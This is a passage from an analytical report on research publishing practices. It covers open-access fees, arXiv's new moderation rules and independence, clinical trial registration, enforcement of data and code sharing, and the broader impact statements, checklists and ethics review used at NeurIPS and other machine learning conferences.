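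The share of papers that are free to read still varies widely by field. *The State of OA* (Heather Piwowar, Jason Priem and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 45% of journal articles published in 2015 were free. In its sample of articles from 2009 to 2015, more than half were free in biomedical research and mathematics, but only around a fifth in chemistry and engineering. These figures are old, and mandates have raised the totals since. They also cover only journals, so they leave out most machine learning papers, which are nearly all free because the leading conferences publish everything openly.

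### Fees in place of subscriptions

Much of the growth of open access outside machine learning came from journals that charge authors. After the 2001 boycott faded, Varmus and his colleagues founded their own journals under the name Public Library of Science and charged authors $1,500 per paper. Some years before *Nature*'s fee, Shieber calculated on his Harvard blog that the vast majority of open journals charged authors nothing, and that those with both an impact factor and a publication fee charged less than $1,000 on average.

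Authors pay more to publish in prestigious journals because their careers depend on it, and promotion committees have given them little reason to publish elsewhere. At €9,500 a paper, a group publishing four papers a year in *Nature*-branded journals would need €38,000. A well-funded laboratory can include this in a grant application. A researcher without a grant can read everyone else's papers but may be unable to afford to publish her own in the same journals. Waivers mainly help authors in the poorest countries, and a theorist at a small European university usually does not qualify.

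Fees also give journals a reason to accept weak papers. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon, working for *Science*, sent versions of a fake and obviously flawed paper to 304 fee-charging journals. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Many of the journals were obscure. He also sent the paper to no subscription journals, so his test cannot show that fees caused the acceptances.

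Researchers in other fields have followed JMLR's example without eliminating author fees. In 2023, 42 editors of the brain-imaging journal *NeuroImage* resigned over the fee its publisher, Elsevier, charged authors. They started a non-profit journal, *Imaging Neuroscience*, which charges less than half as much.

Funders have tried to limit prices, with modest results. The first version of Plan S promised to standardise and cap publication fees, but the revised version mainly asked publishers to justify them. The Gates Foundation stopped paying article processing charges in 2025 and told its researchers to post preprints. In July 2025 NIH announced plans to limit what its grants can pay for publication. It sought comments on options that included paying nothing and paying up to $2,000 per paper, or $3,000 if the journal paid its reviewers. Under a $2,000 limit, a researcher who wanted to publish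 openly in a *Nature* journal would have to find most of the fee elsewhere. Such a limit hurts researchers more than publishers unless researchers are willing to submit to cheaper journals.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose conferences include some on machine learning and data mining, made all its publications open access in January 2026. Participating universities pay an annual sum based on how much their researchers publish, and the ACM expected these agreements to cover about 70–75% of its conference papers. Other authors pay a charge unless they qualify for a waiver. For 2026, the ACM cut this charge for conference papers to $250 for members and $350 for non-members. Universities that publish many papers now bear most of the cost, and companies or colleges that only read them pay nothing.

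NeurIPS charges no publication fee, but its registration rule means that authors or their employers pay part of the cost of its free proceedings.

Publishers reasonably argue that somebody must pay for careful selection and editing. A spokesperson for *Nature Machine Intelligence* told Retraction Watch that it was fairer to spread the cost of a selective journal among many readers than to charge it to a few authors. When journals charge authors, the fees for accepted papers must also cover the staff time spent on rejected ones. Ginsparg did not object to subscriptions. Price quotes him as praising the signatories' "principled stand" but doubting their hopes for journals free to everyone, because systematic quality control takes a lot of labour.

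Many learned societies also worry about losing journal income because they use it to pay for meetings, prizes and student grants. When the White House announced its 2022 open-access policy, the Association of American Publishers complained that the government had not properly consulted publishers on a decision with serious economic consequences. A society with one journal is less able to absorb a loss than a company with thousands. A university press or large society can replace subscriptions with library agreements, as the ACM did, but only if enough universities sign.

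One journal may charge €9,500 to publish an article while others manage on a fraction of that. Selectivity accounts for some of the difference, and the rest is probably what authors and their funders will pay for a famous name. In machine learning, researchers run the prestigious conferences, so no company can charge for prestige in the same way.

### arXiv's new limits

arXiv received an average of 24,000 submissions a month by 2026 and needed a staff of nearly 30. Free posting had always had a cost in quality. Even Dietterich, while campaigning for open access, told The Register that arXiv contained a "huge amount of slapdash work". AI models have since made such papers much faster to write.

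In October 2025 arXiv tightened its moderation in computer science. Review articles and position papers must be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must supply proof, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject papers without it. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained of reviews that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Ordinary research papers are unaffected.

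Reviews and position papers must now pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Someone who wants to argue that machine learning should change how it handles dangerous findings can submit the argument to a conference's position paper track and wait several months, or post it on a personal website, where fewer people will see it. The rule saves volunteer moderators a lot of reading, but it treats a careful essay by an unknown author the same way as a machine-written survey.

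arXiv has also changed hands. It left Cornell on 1 July 2026 and became an independent non-profit organisation, with a board of eight. infoDOCKET (2026) reported the appointment of its first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, who took up the post in August. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a charity that has long supported arXiv, appointed the first board and will keep a formal role for up to five years.

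Money was one of the main reasons for arXiv's move to independence from Cornell. Science (2026) quoted a concern that donors hesitated to give money to Cornell without being sure it would reach arXiv. The biology and medicine servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, had left their parent laboratory the year before for similar reasons. arXiv's leaders told Physics Today (2026) that they expected independence to bring in more support, so that they would not have to act against arXiv's mission.

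The new organisation has promised to remain free to use. It depends on the Simons Foundation, donations, and membership fees from libraries and research laboratories. Researchers at these institutions could post and read papers there even if their employers paid nothing.

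## What made trial registration, data sharing and code sharing take hold

Preparing a paper's data or code for others to use can take weeks, unlike posting a preprint. The author has to label files, write instructions and answer questions from strangers, and most of the benefit goes to other researchers. Medicine, psychology and economics have tried to get authors to do this work, and the main machine learning conferences followed in about 2019. Authors have often complied in name only, by promising data they never send or linking to a repository that contains no code, but a few rules did change what authors do.

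### Registering a trial before it starts

To register a clinical trial, researchers enter it in a public database before the first patient joins and state which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. This takes little time but limits what they can claim later. If a heart drug fails to prevent deaths but lowers blood pressure, researchers who never registered the trial can present blood pressure as the outcome they set out to measure. They can also leave a failed trial unpublished without anyone knowing it took place.

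The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many researchers ignored it for several years. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that from July 2005 researchers had to register a trial before enrolling anyone, while those with trials already under way had until September. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the registry, reported that it grew from 13,153 trials in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%.

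Researchers had to register a trial before enrolling its first patient, so they could not put registration off. They also could not easily avoid it by choosing another journal, because the most prestigious journals had adopted the requirement together. An editor could check compliance in minutes by looking up the registration number and comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled.

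Editors did not always check much beyond the registration number. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials from leading medical journals and found that researchers had registered only 46% of them before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 31% of the trials that met this standard, the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to see how registration affects findings. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of them registered, 2 (8%) did.

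Other things besides registration changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. The trials also came from a single funder, and the dividing line falls five years before the editors' rule, so the comparison cannot show what that rule achieved. Still, the later trials' other results support registration as a cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier share.

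### Reporting the results

Publication of trial results has proved harder to enforce than trial registration. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Regulations in force since January 2017 detail this requirement, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors who don't comply more than $10,000 a day.

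Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the law. They found, in *The Lancet* in 2020, that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and on time for 41%. Companies did better than universities. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in 2021.

Compliance is much higher among trials that companies use to get a drug approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had registered all 41 trials that the law covered and posted results for every one, usually within 30 days of the drug's approval. Of the 101 trials that the law did not cover, they had registered 65 and posted results for 10. A company applying for approval must certify that it has complied, and it cannot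 sell the drug without the FDA's consent, whereas a university researcher with a failed trial and no product to sell needs nothing from the FDA. The sample is small, though, and companies with newly approved drugs may also have complied because they had good news to report.

Many other trials fall outside the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 completed trials without results on the American registry. It counted only four of these trials as covered by the law, but the true number was probably higher because a court ruling that year had extended the law to older trials.

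Posted results can also disagree with the published paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they compared. A discrepancy may be trivial, but checking whether it is requires a close reading of both documents, which takes far longer than checking a date.

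### Data "available on request"

The medical editors were less demanding about data than about registration. Since 2018 they have required papers on trials to include a statement about data sharing, but authors can comply by stating that they will not share their data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before the change with 65 from after it. The number with a statement rose from none to 11. Five of those 11 offered data on request, but the study's researchers could not reach any of the five teams by the procedures given. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each period.

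The largest test of promises to share data covered journals that required a data sharing statement. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak examined all 3,556 articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. Of these, 96% had a statement, most often an offer to provide data on reasonable request. The researchers then requested data for 1,792 papers whose statements offered to share it. They got 254 replies and received data for only 122 papers, or 6.8%. They concluded that authors who had promised to share were no more likely to do so than authors who had not.

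Some of the refusals were reasonable. According to The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022), authors said that they lacked patients' consent or ethical approval, had moved to another institution, or had misplaced the files. But an author without consent to share should not have offered the data, and nobody at the journal had asked to see it. Other authors may have had motives they did not mention. Gabelica's thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (2021), discusses researchers' fears that someone will find a mistake in their data or get credit for a discovery they missed.

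Authors may also ignore a survey but answer a colleague who has a specific use for the data, so 6.8% could underestimate ordinary sharing. In an earlier study, *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) sent individual requests to ten authors and received only one dataset. Four authors refused, and still refused when reminded of the journal's explicit policy. The journal had already published their papers, so it had little leverage over them.

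A journal can avoid this problem by requiring authors to deposit data in a public repository before publication, so that an editor can check the link. *PLOS ONE* prefers this method but accepts others. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 of the journal's papers and found that only about 20% of data statements pointed to a repository. More often, authors stated that the data were in the paper or its supplementary files, which may not be enough to repeat the analysis.

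*Codifying Collegiality* describes a survey in which 90% of life scientists said they always deposited data in an outside repository when a journal required it. People tend to overstate their good conduct in surveys, but structural biologists' routine use of the Protein Data Bank suggests that the habit is real in some fields. Geneticists with NIH grants have had an additional reason to comply. They must deposit data from large studies of genetic variation, but for 12 months only they and their collaborators may publish work based on it, which removes much of the risk that rivals will use the data to publish before them.

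### Badges for open data

Some journals have tried rewarding authors who share. In January 2014 *Psychological Science* began awarding badges to papers whose authors showed that they had put their data in an open repository. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared papers from before and after the change. The share reporting open data rose from 1.5% in the first half of 2012 to 39.4% in the first half of 2015, according to *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*. The share changed little at comparable journals without badges.

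*Incentivising research data sharing*, a later randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, found no such effect. Few authors shared data, whether or not the journal offered them a badge. Randomisation makes this the better test of what a badge does on its own. *Psychological Science* had introduced other reforms in the same month as its badges, at a time when psychologists were arguing fiercely about findings that nobody could repeat. Authors who cared about openness may also have been drawn to the journal.

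The two results can both be right. Medical authors face consent and privacy questions that many psychologists do not, and badges don't resolve them. Offering badges to some authors at random also can't reproduce the effect of a whole journal adopting them, where readers start to notice which papers have none.

Where authors earned badges, other researchers could get the data but often could not reproduce the published numbers. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to recalculate the results of 25 articles with open data badges. The researchers succeeded with nine on their own and with six more after help from the authors. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mainly because the papers described the analysis unclearly.

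### Journals that run the code

Economics journals learned that compulsory archives need oversight. The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* required authors to deposit the data and code behind their results, but most did not comply. When Bruce McCullough and colleagues (2006) examined more than 150 of its empirical articles, they could replicate fewer than 15.

Since 2019 the American Economic Association has employed a data editor whose team runs the authors' code before publication and checks whether the output matches the tables in the paper. If it does not, the authors must correct the files. An editor has already conditionally accepted the paper by this stage, so the authors have a strong incentive to cooperate.

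The best evidence that reviewing files before publication works comes from *Management Science*, a business journal that began requiring data and code in 2019 and appointed an editor to review what authors sent. Miloš Fišar and colleagues (2024) then recruited more than 700 researchers to try to reproduce the results of nearly 500 of its articles. Before the policy, only 12% of articles came with usable materials, and the researchers could largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all articles. Under the policy, they could largely reproduce 68% of all articles. Most of the remaining failures involved data that they could not obtain, often because it was confidential or belonged to a company. The comparison is not randomised, but such a large increase is hard to attribute to a general trend.

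### Code at NeurIPS

Machine learning experiments run on computers, so they should be easier to share than trials or surveys. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme with a code policy, a checklist and a challenge in which volunteers tried to repeat published work. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the outcome.

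NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors could wait until the final version to provide it. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues judged a voluntary policy sufficient for the time being. ICML reached 67% that year by strongly encouraging code and promising to consider it in decisions. Since code sharing rose at both conferences, some of the increase at NeurIPS might have happened without the policy.

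Company researchers had objected that their software was proprietary. Many of them held their code back at submission and released it after NeurIPS accepted the paper. Reviewers reported that authors had supplied code in 5,298 cases. They looked at the code in 2,255 cases and found it useful in 1,315. Papers with code received higher scores, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to share code.

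Volunteers took on 173 papers for the challenge, often as a university course project, and the organisers reviewed 84 reports. Professors can assign and grade this work, so students receive a reward that the conference does not provide.

The 2019 figures counted papers that came with code or a link to it. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked where such links led. They used an AI model to find the most likely code link in each paper accepted by five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and then to examine the repository. Of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2021, 66% appeared to have a code link, 48% had one that still led to a repository the researchers could copy, and 38% had a repository containing code to train or test the model. Some links had probably died since publication, and the AI model sometimes picked a link to something else, but counting links still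 clearly overstates how much code other researchers can use. Counts can also be too low. *Paper2Code* (2025) put the share of 2024 papers with code at 19.5%, but it looked for links only in the abstracts.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences, but their tables show a milder change at the two largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The share of accepted papers with any code fell from 51% to 49% at NeurIPS and stayed at about 44% at ICML. The share with training code fell further at NeurIPS, from 47% to 36%. Without training code, readers can use a finished model to confirm that the results are real, but they can't see how the results were obtained.

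Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without. They do not claim that the code caused the difference, and researchers may share code mainly for their best work, as they may with free copies of papers. But a researcher who believes that sharing code brings citations has a reason to do it even though no conference requires it.

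### Whether the code works

Released code often fails when someone else tries to use it. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Daniel Olszewski and colleagues tested the code from nearly 300 machine learning papers at leading security conferences, more than half of it would not run.

Code that runs can still be wrong. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. In more than half of these, the program silently used the wrong set-up, such as settings different from those in the paper. The collection includes only papers with at least one reported problem, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

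Li and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the problems by reading the paper and the code without running anything. For 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent listed at least one problem related to one a user had reported. For 60%, it identified a reported problem exactly. Each run cost $1.26 on average. The agents rarely still reported a problem after the authors had fixed it, but the study did not measure how many of the agents' other reports were false.

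Conferences currently make few such checks. NeurIPS encouraged authors to upload code in 2026, but did not require reviewers to look at supplementary material. Authors do not always meet even simple requests. NeurIPS asks them to include a licence for their code, but *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that NeurIPS repositories were less likely to have one than ICML or ICLR repositories.

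Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their experiment logs, the model's outputs and the short program that turns those outputs into scores. Instead of checking the full code, a reviewer would run that program and compare the scores with those in the paper. Five experienced reviewers who tried this needed about five minutes for a simple case and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. A dishonest author could still forge the outputs, but the check would catch honest mistakes and make fraud harder to excuse.

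In 2026 NeurIPS also created a track for reproducibility studies. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers acknowledge that the field does not easily reward such studies, because they offer no new method or record score. The track accepts careful confirmations as well as failures to reproduce a result. However, under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so a committee that counts NeurIPS papers may leave it out. Even for this track, the organisers strongly recommend that authors share their code but do not require it.

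### Conditions for real compliance

Compliance was strongest where authors needed a gatekeeper's approval and somebody looked at what they had done before giving it.

| Rule | What authors lose by ignoring it | What a checker has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration, from 2005 | Publication in leading medical journals | Look up a number and compare dates | Registered trials up 73% in five months |
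| Posting trial results under US law | Potentially a fine, but none imposed by 2020 | Look for an entry in the registry | 41% on time |
| Data on request at BioMed Central | Nothing once the paper is out | Write to the author and wait | 7% sent data |
| Data and code at *Management Science* | Publication | Review the files | 68% largely reproducible |
| Code at NeurIPS | Nothing | Open the link and run the code | About half of papers have code |

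The cases suggest that these practices take hold under four conditions, though each has exceptions: authors must comply to get something they need, such as publication; compliance is easy to check; someone actually checks it; and competitors face the same rule.

Authors sometimes share code or results without being forced to. About half of NeurIPS papers come with code that nobody required, and *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that nearly half of the studies with posted results did not seem to be legally required to post them. Some of those studies' sponsors may have been following a funder's policy or a company's own routine. Voluntary sharing can evidently spread widely when it brings citations or takes little effort. An enforced requirement matters most for authors who would not otherwise share, much as NIH's deposit rule did for open access.

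In economics, code sharing took hold without cheap checks. Running a stranger's code can take days, but the American Economic Association pays staff to do it and limits the work to papers it is about to publish. A machine learning conference could do the same. At $1.26 per paper, an AI agent could read the code of all 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 for less than $7,000, although people would still have to judge the problems it reported. Being cheap to check is also not enough for a practice to take hold, since authors still leave out licence files even though software could detect the omission almost for free.

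Weather services share data without anyone auditing them. They agreed on a common standard for observations in Vienna in 1873 and, as Gabelica notes, have exchanged data daily ever since. Each service needs the others' observations for its own forecasts, and a missing report is obvious the same day. Researchers rarely benefit so immediately from sharing data or code, and the person who finds a file missing is usually a stranger with no influence over the author.

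Finally, a journal can sometimes act before its competitors do. *Management Science* adopted its policy without waiting for every other business journal to do the same. It could ask for the files late in the process, when an author who objected would have to give up a nearly certain publication and start again elsewhere. NeurIPS could also require working code with the final version of an accepted paper, and few authors would withdraw over it. This works only for tasks that authors can still do after acceptance. Registering a trial is useless once the results are in, so the medical journals had to announce their rule in advance, and they were much more likely to succeed by acting together.

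## Impact statements, checklists and ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a broader impact statement describing the likely social consequences of their work. Software can check that a paper contains this statement, but judging whether the author was honest about possible harm requires a careful reader. After one year the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist but kept ethics review.

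### The 2020 requirement

Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that computer scientists use peer review to reduce the harm their field causes. The NeurIPS organisers gave a similar reason for the new rule, writing that as machine learning affected more of society, researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. Authors had to discuss both good and bad outcomes, though those with very theoretical papers could state that this did not apply.

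The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the impact statement was adequate but promised not to reject a paper solely because of a poor one. They could still reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, according to the call for papers quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*.

Reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers passed those with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the advisers received 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove a problematic dataset. It had received 9,467 submissions that year, so about one in 730 reached an adviser.

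Universities have a stronger form of oversight for research on people. An institutional review board (IRB) must usually approve such a study before it begins, and can require changes to the design. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a conference sees the work only when it is finished. An ethics adviser can then ask for a new paragraph or the removal of a dataset, but it is too late to suggest a different experiment. But IRBs mainly consider the people taking part in a study, not everyone the results might eventually affect.

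### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, some of whose co-authors worked mainly on misuse, fairness and other ethical questions.

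To find out how many authors had declined to write a statement, the researchers read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer. They classed 185, about 10% of the total, as opting out. They found 74 statements ambiguous, for instance where an author wrote that the question did not apply and then mentioned a practical use. They counted 45 of these as opting out, so the true share could be from 7% to 11%. Differences between subject areas were much larger than this uncertainty.

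| Subject area | Share opting out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement even though NeurIPS had told their authors they could skip it. Ashurst and colleagues regard this as a sign that authors took the opportunity to reflect. It could also reflect caution, since an author who does not know what reviewers want will probably write something.

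The researchers also tried to measure whether authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Using WordNet, a database of related English words, they listed synonyms for "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", and counted how often each appeared without a negation. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive", 3.6 for "negative", 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation".

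Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy. An author can describe a benefit, such as helping doctors detect tumours, without using any word on the list. "Positive" and "negative" are also technical terms in machine learning, as in "false positive". A count also gives the same weight to a trivial risk as to an admission that the method would make mass surveillance cheaper.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reading a sample of 300 statements and sorting their contents into themes. Some authors left out harms, claimed there were none or mentioned them only briefly, which supports the result of the word counts. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, environmental effects in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. In the full set, Ashurst and colleagues found the word "privacy" 403 times, "safety" 202 times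 and "malicious" 113 times. Most authors seem to have written about problems the field already discussed.

Both analyses covered only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether authors who admitted serious risks had a lower chance of acceptance. A student deciding what to write would find that more useful to know than the average length of other people's statements.

### How long authors spent on it

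Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and almost half spent less than one. About 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors.

More than three-quarters of respondents believed that reviewers had not considered the impact statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Even so, 43% were confident that theirs met the requirement. Authors have little reason to spend more time on a statement if they expect nobody to judge it.

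Some respondents resented the task. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified, or expected authors would soon copy from earlier papers. A few supporters said thinking about the question had been the most valuable part. When asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements.

The survey was small, and Abuhamad and Rheault distributed it through social media, email lists and chat groups, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. But the short working times reported in the survey are consistent with the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found.

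### From a statement to a checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility in how they discussed the effects of their work. They replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility. It included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper. The question left out benefits, which authors had described with little prompting.

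The change made discussion of social impact compete with the rest of the paper for space. In 2020 the impact statement did not count towards the page limit. From 2021 any discussion of social impact did, and although NeurIPS gave authors an additional page, they could fill it with more experiments. Under the 2026 rules the discussion still has to fit within the page limit. The student from the earlier example, who has nine pages and a close rival, would give up part of a results table to describe how someone might misuse her method.

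NeurIPS added a Code of Ethics in 2023. In NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), the organisers called it a minimal standard and argued that researchers could no longer simply assume that their work would do more good than harm. The 2026 handbook covers three matters under this code:

- On harms, authors should consider whether people could foreseeably use the technology to injure or kill, discriminate, commit fraud, harass or impersonate someone. They should also consider security weaknesses and damage to the environment.
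- On release, they should document datasets and models using a standard template and attach licences that state the intended uses and limitations. Risky models call for further safeguards.
- On disclosure, they should report known or anticipated consequences, either through the checklist or in a separate section.

A few NeurIPS provisions are firm. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Most of the provisions on harm, however, only require authors to "consider" something, which reviewers cannot check. The stated penalties are severe. NeurIPS may reject a paper, revoke its publication later, share the authors' names with other conferences and inform their employers.

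### How a paper reaches ethics review

Ethics review at NeurIPS now begins with a question on the reviewer's form. The reviewer can report no concerns or very minor ones, report a clear major concern that needs no expert opinion, or request an ethics review in one or more of eight areas. The areas include research on human subjects, data privacy and consent, safety and security, and human rights. Area chairs can also flag papers. Ethics reviewers then comment on flagged papers, the authors may answer, and the ordinary reviewers and area chair consider the comments.

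NeurIPS tells reviewers to request an ethics review only for problems that would justify rejection if confirmed. It also asks reviewers who flag a paper not to lower their score before the ethics review, since doing both would penalise the authors twice for the same suspicion. Ethical problems can still affect the overall score. The highest score, 6, requires a paper to have no unaddressed ethical considerations, and the description of the lowest, 1, lists them as an example of a flaw.

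The instructions are less clear about an author who leaves out a paper's social effects. A "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection, but the handbook gives failure to discuss dual use (harmful as well as beneficial applications) as an example of a clear ethical concern. In that case the area chair may ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. The consequences of an omission will therefore depend on who handles the paper.

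### What ethics review has changed

NeurIPS published its most detailed ethics review results for 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, which all eight met, and rejected one because its authors could not realistically have fixed the problems in time. NeurIPS has reported more flags in later years, but less about their outcomes.

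| NeurIPS year and track | Submissions | Papers reviewed or flagged | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 419 flagged | 103 had no apparent ethical issue |
| 2022, datasets | 447 | 81 flagged | 31 had confirmed issues |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 flagged | Not given |
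| 2023, datasets | 976 | 107 flagged | Not given |

The 2022 flag counts come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 for the main track and 112 for the datasets and benchmarks track, so comparisons between years are rough. Of the 31 datasets papers with confirmed issues, Luccioni and colleagues classed the issues in 25 as serious. They judged only four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to the track's organisers.

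Ethics review led to only one rejection among 9,122 submissions, far fewer than the 497 papers that ICML rejected in 2026 over reviewers' use of chatbots. But rejections are a poor measure of ethics review, because its organisers mainly wanted to educate authors. Ethics reviewers in 2021 often asked for a fuller discussion of risks and sometimes for additional experiments, a different dataset or restrictions on distributing code. Bengio and colleagues say that some authors made significant improvements as a result, though authors responded to only 31% of the ethics reviews. Conditional acceptance worked every time; as with the data and code checks at *Management Science*, authors had a nearly certain publication to lose.

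Identifying the papers that needed ethics review was harder. Only eight papers in 2021 had flags from more than one reviewer. That year's consistency experiment, in which two committees judged the same 882 submissions, better shows how much depended on chance. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common, though random flagging would have produced an overlap of only about 0.6 papers.

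Ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% and they split on another 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. Others had missed papers that used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons, or that generated faces and voices. The organisers found these papers late in the process by searching for keywords.

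NeurIPS accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethics review in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Reviewers sometimes flagged papers they disliked, so the flags themselves may not have caused the lower acceptance rate. Even so, an author who sees these figures may prefer not to draw attention to possible misuse.

The share of papers flagged for ethics review fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023. For the main track, at least, a change to the form is a more likely explanation than the one the organisers of the 2023 review gave, that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area of concern, and they did so for 80 of the 362 flagged papers. In 2023 they had to name one. Without those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. The fall in the datasets track, from 25% to 11%, is too large to dismiss, but it could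 mean either that papers improved or that reviewers were less suspicious.

Outsiders cannot easily trace what happened to individual papers. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but it does not publicly label flagged submissions, and authors decide whether to release their ethics reviews. Chen and Hyland (2025), who co-chaired that year's ethics review committee, describe this as a way to limit authors' exposure. The policy protects people whose papers a reviewer flagged by mistake, but it also gives other authors fewer examples of what ethics reviewers object to, even though respondents to the 2020 survey wanted examples most.

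### Other conferences

Conferences differ in what they ask of authors, from ICML's stock sentence to ICLR's optional statement, and in how they allocate ethics reviewers' time. In 2021, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper so that rejected authors would also learn from the review. It later accepted 16% of the 265 flagged papers, or about 42. For its 2023 conference, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 and reviewed lower-scoring ones only if it was considering accepting them. ICLR's approach uses scarce experts more efficiently, but authors with weak papers get no ethics advice before they submit elsewhere.

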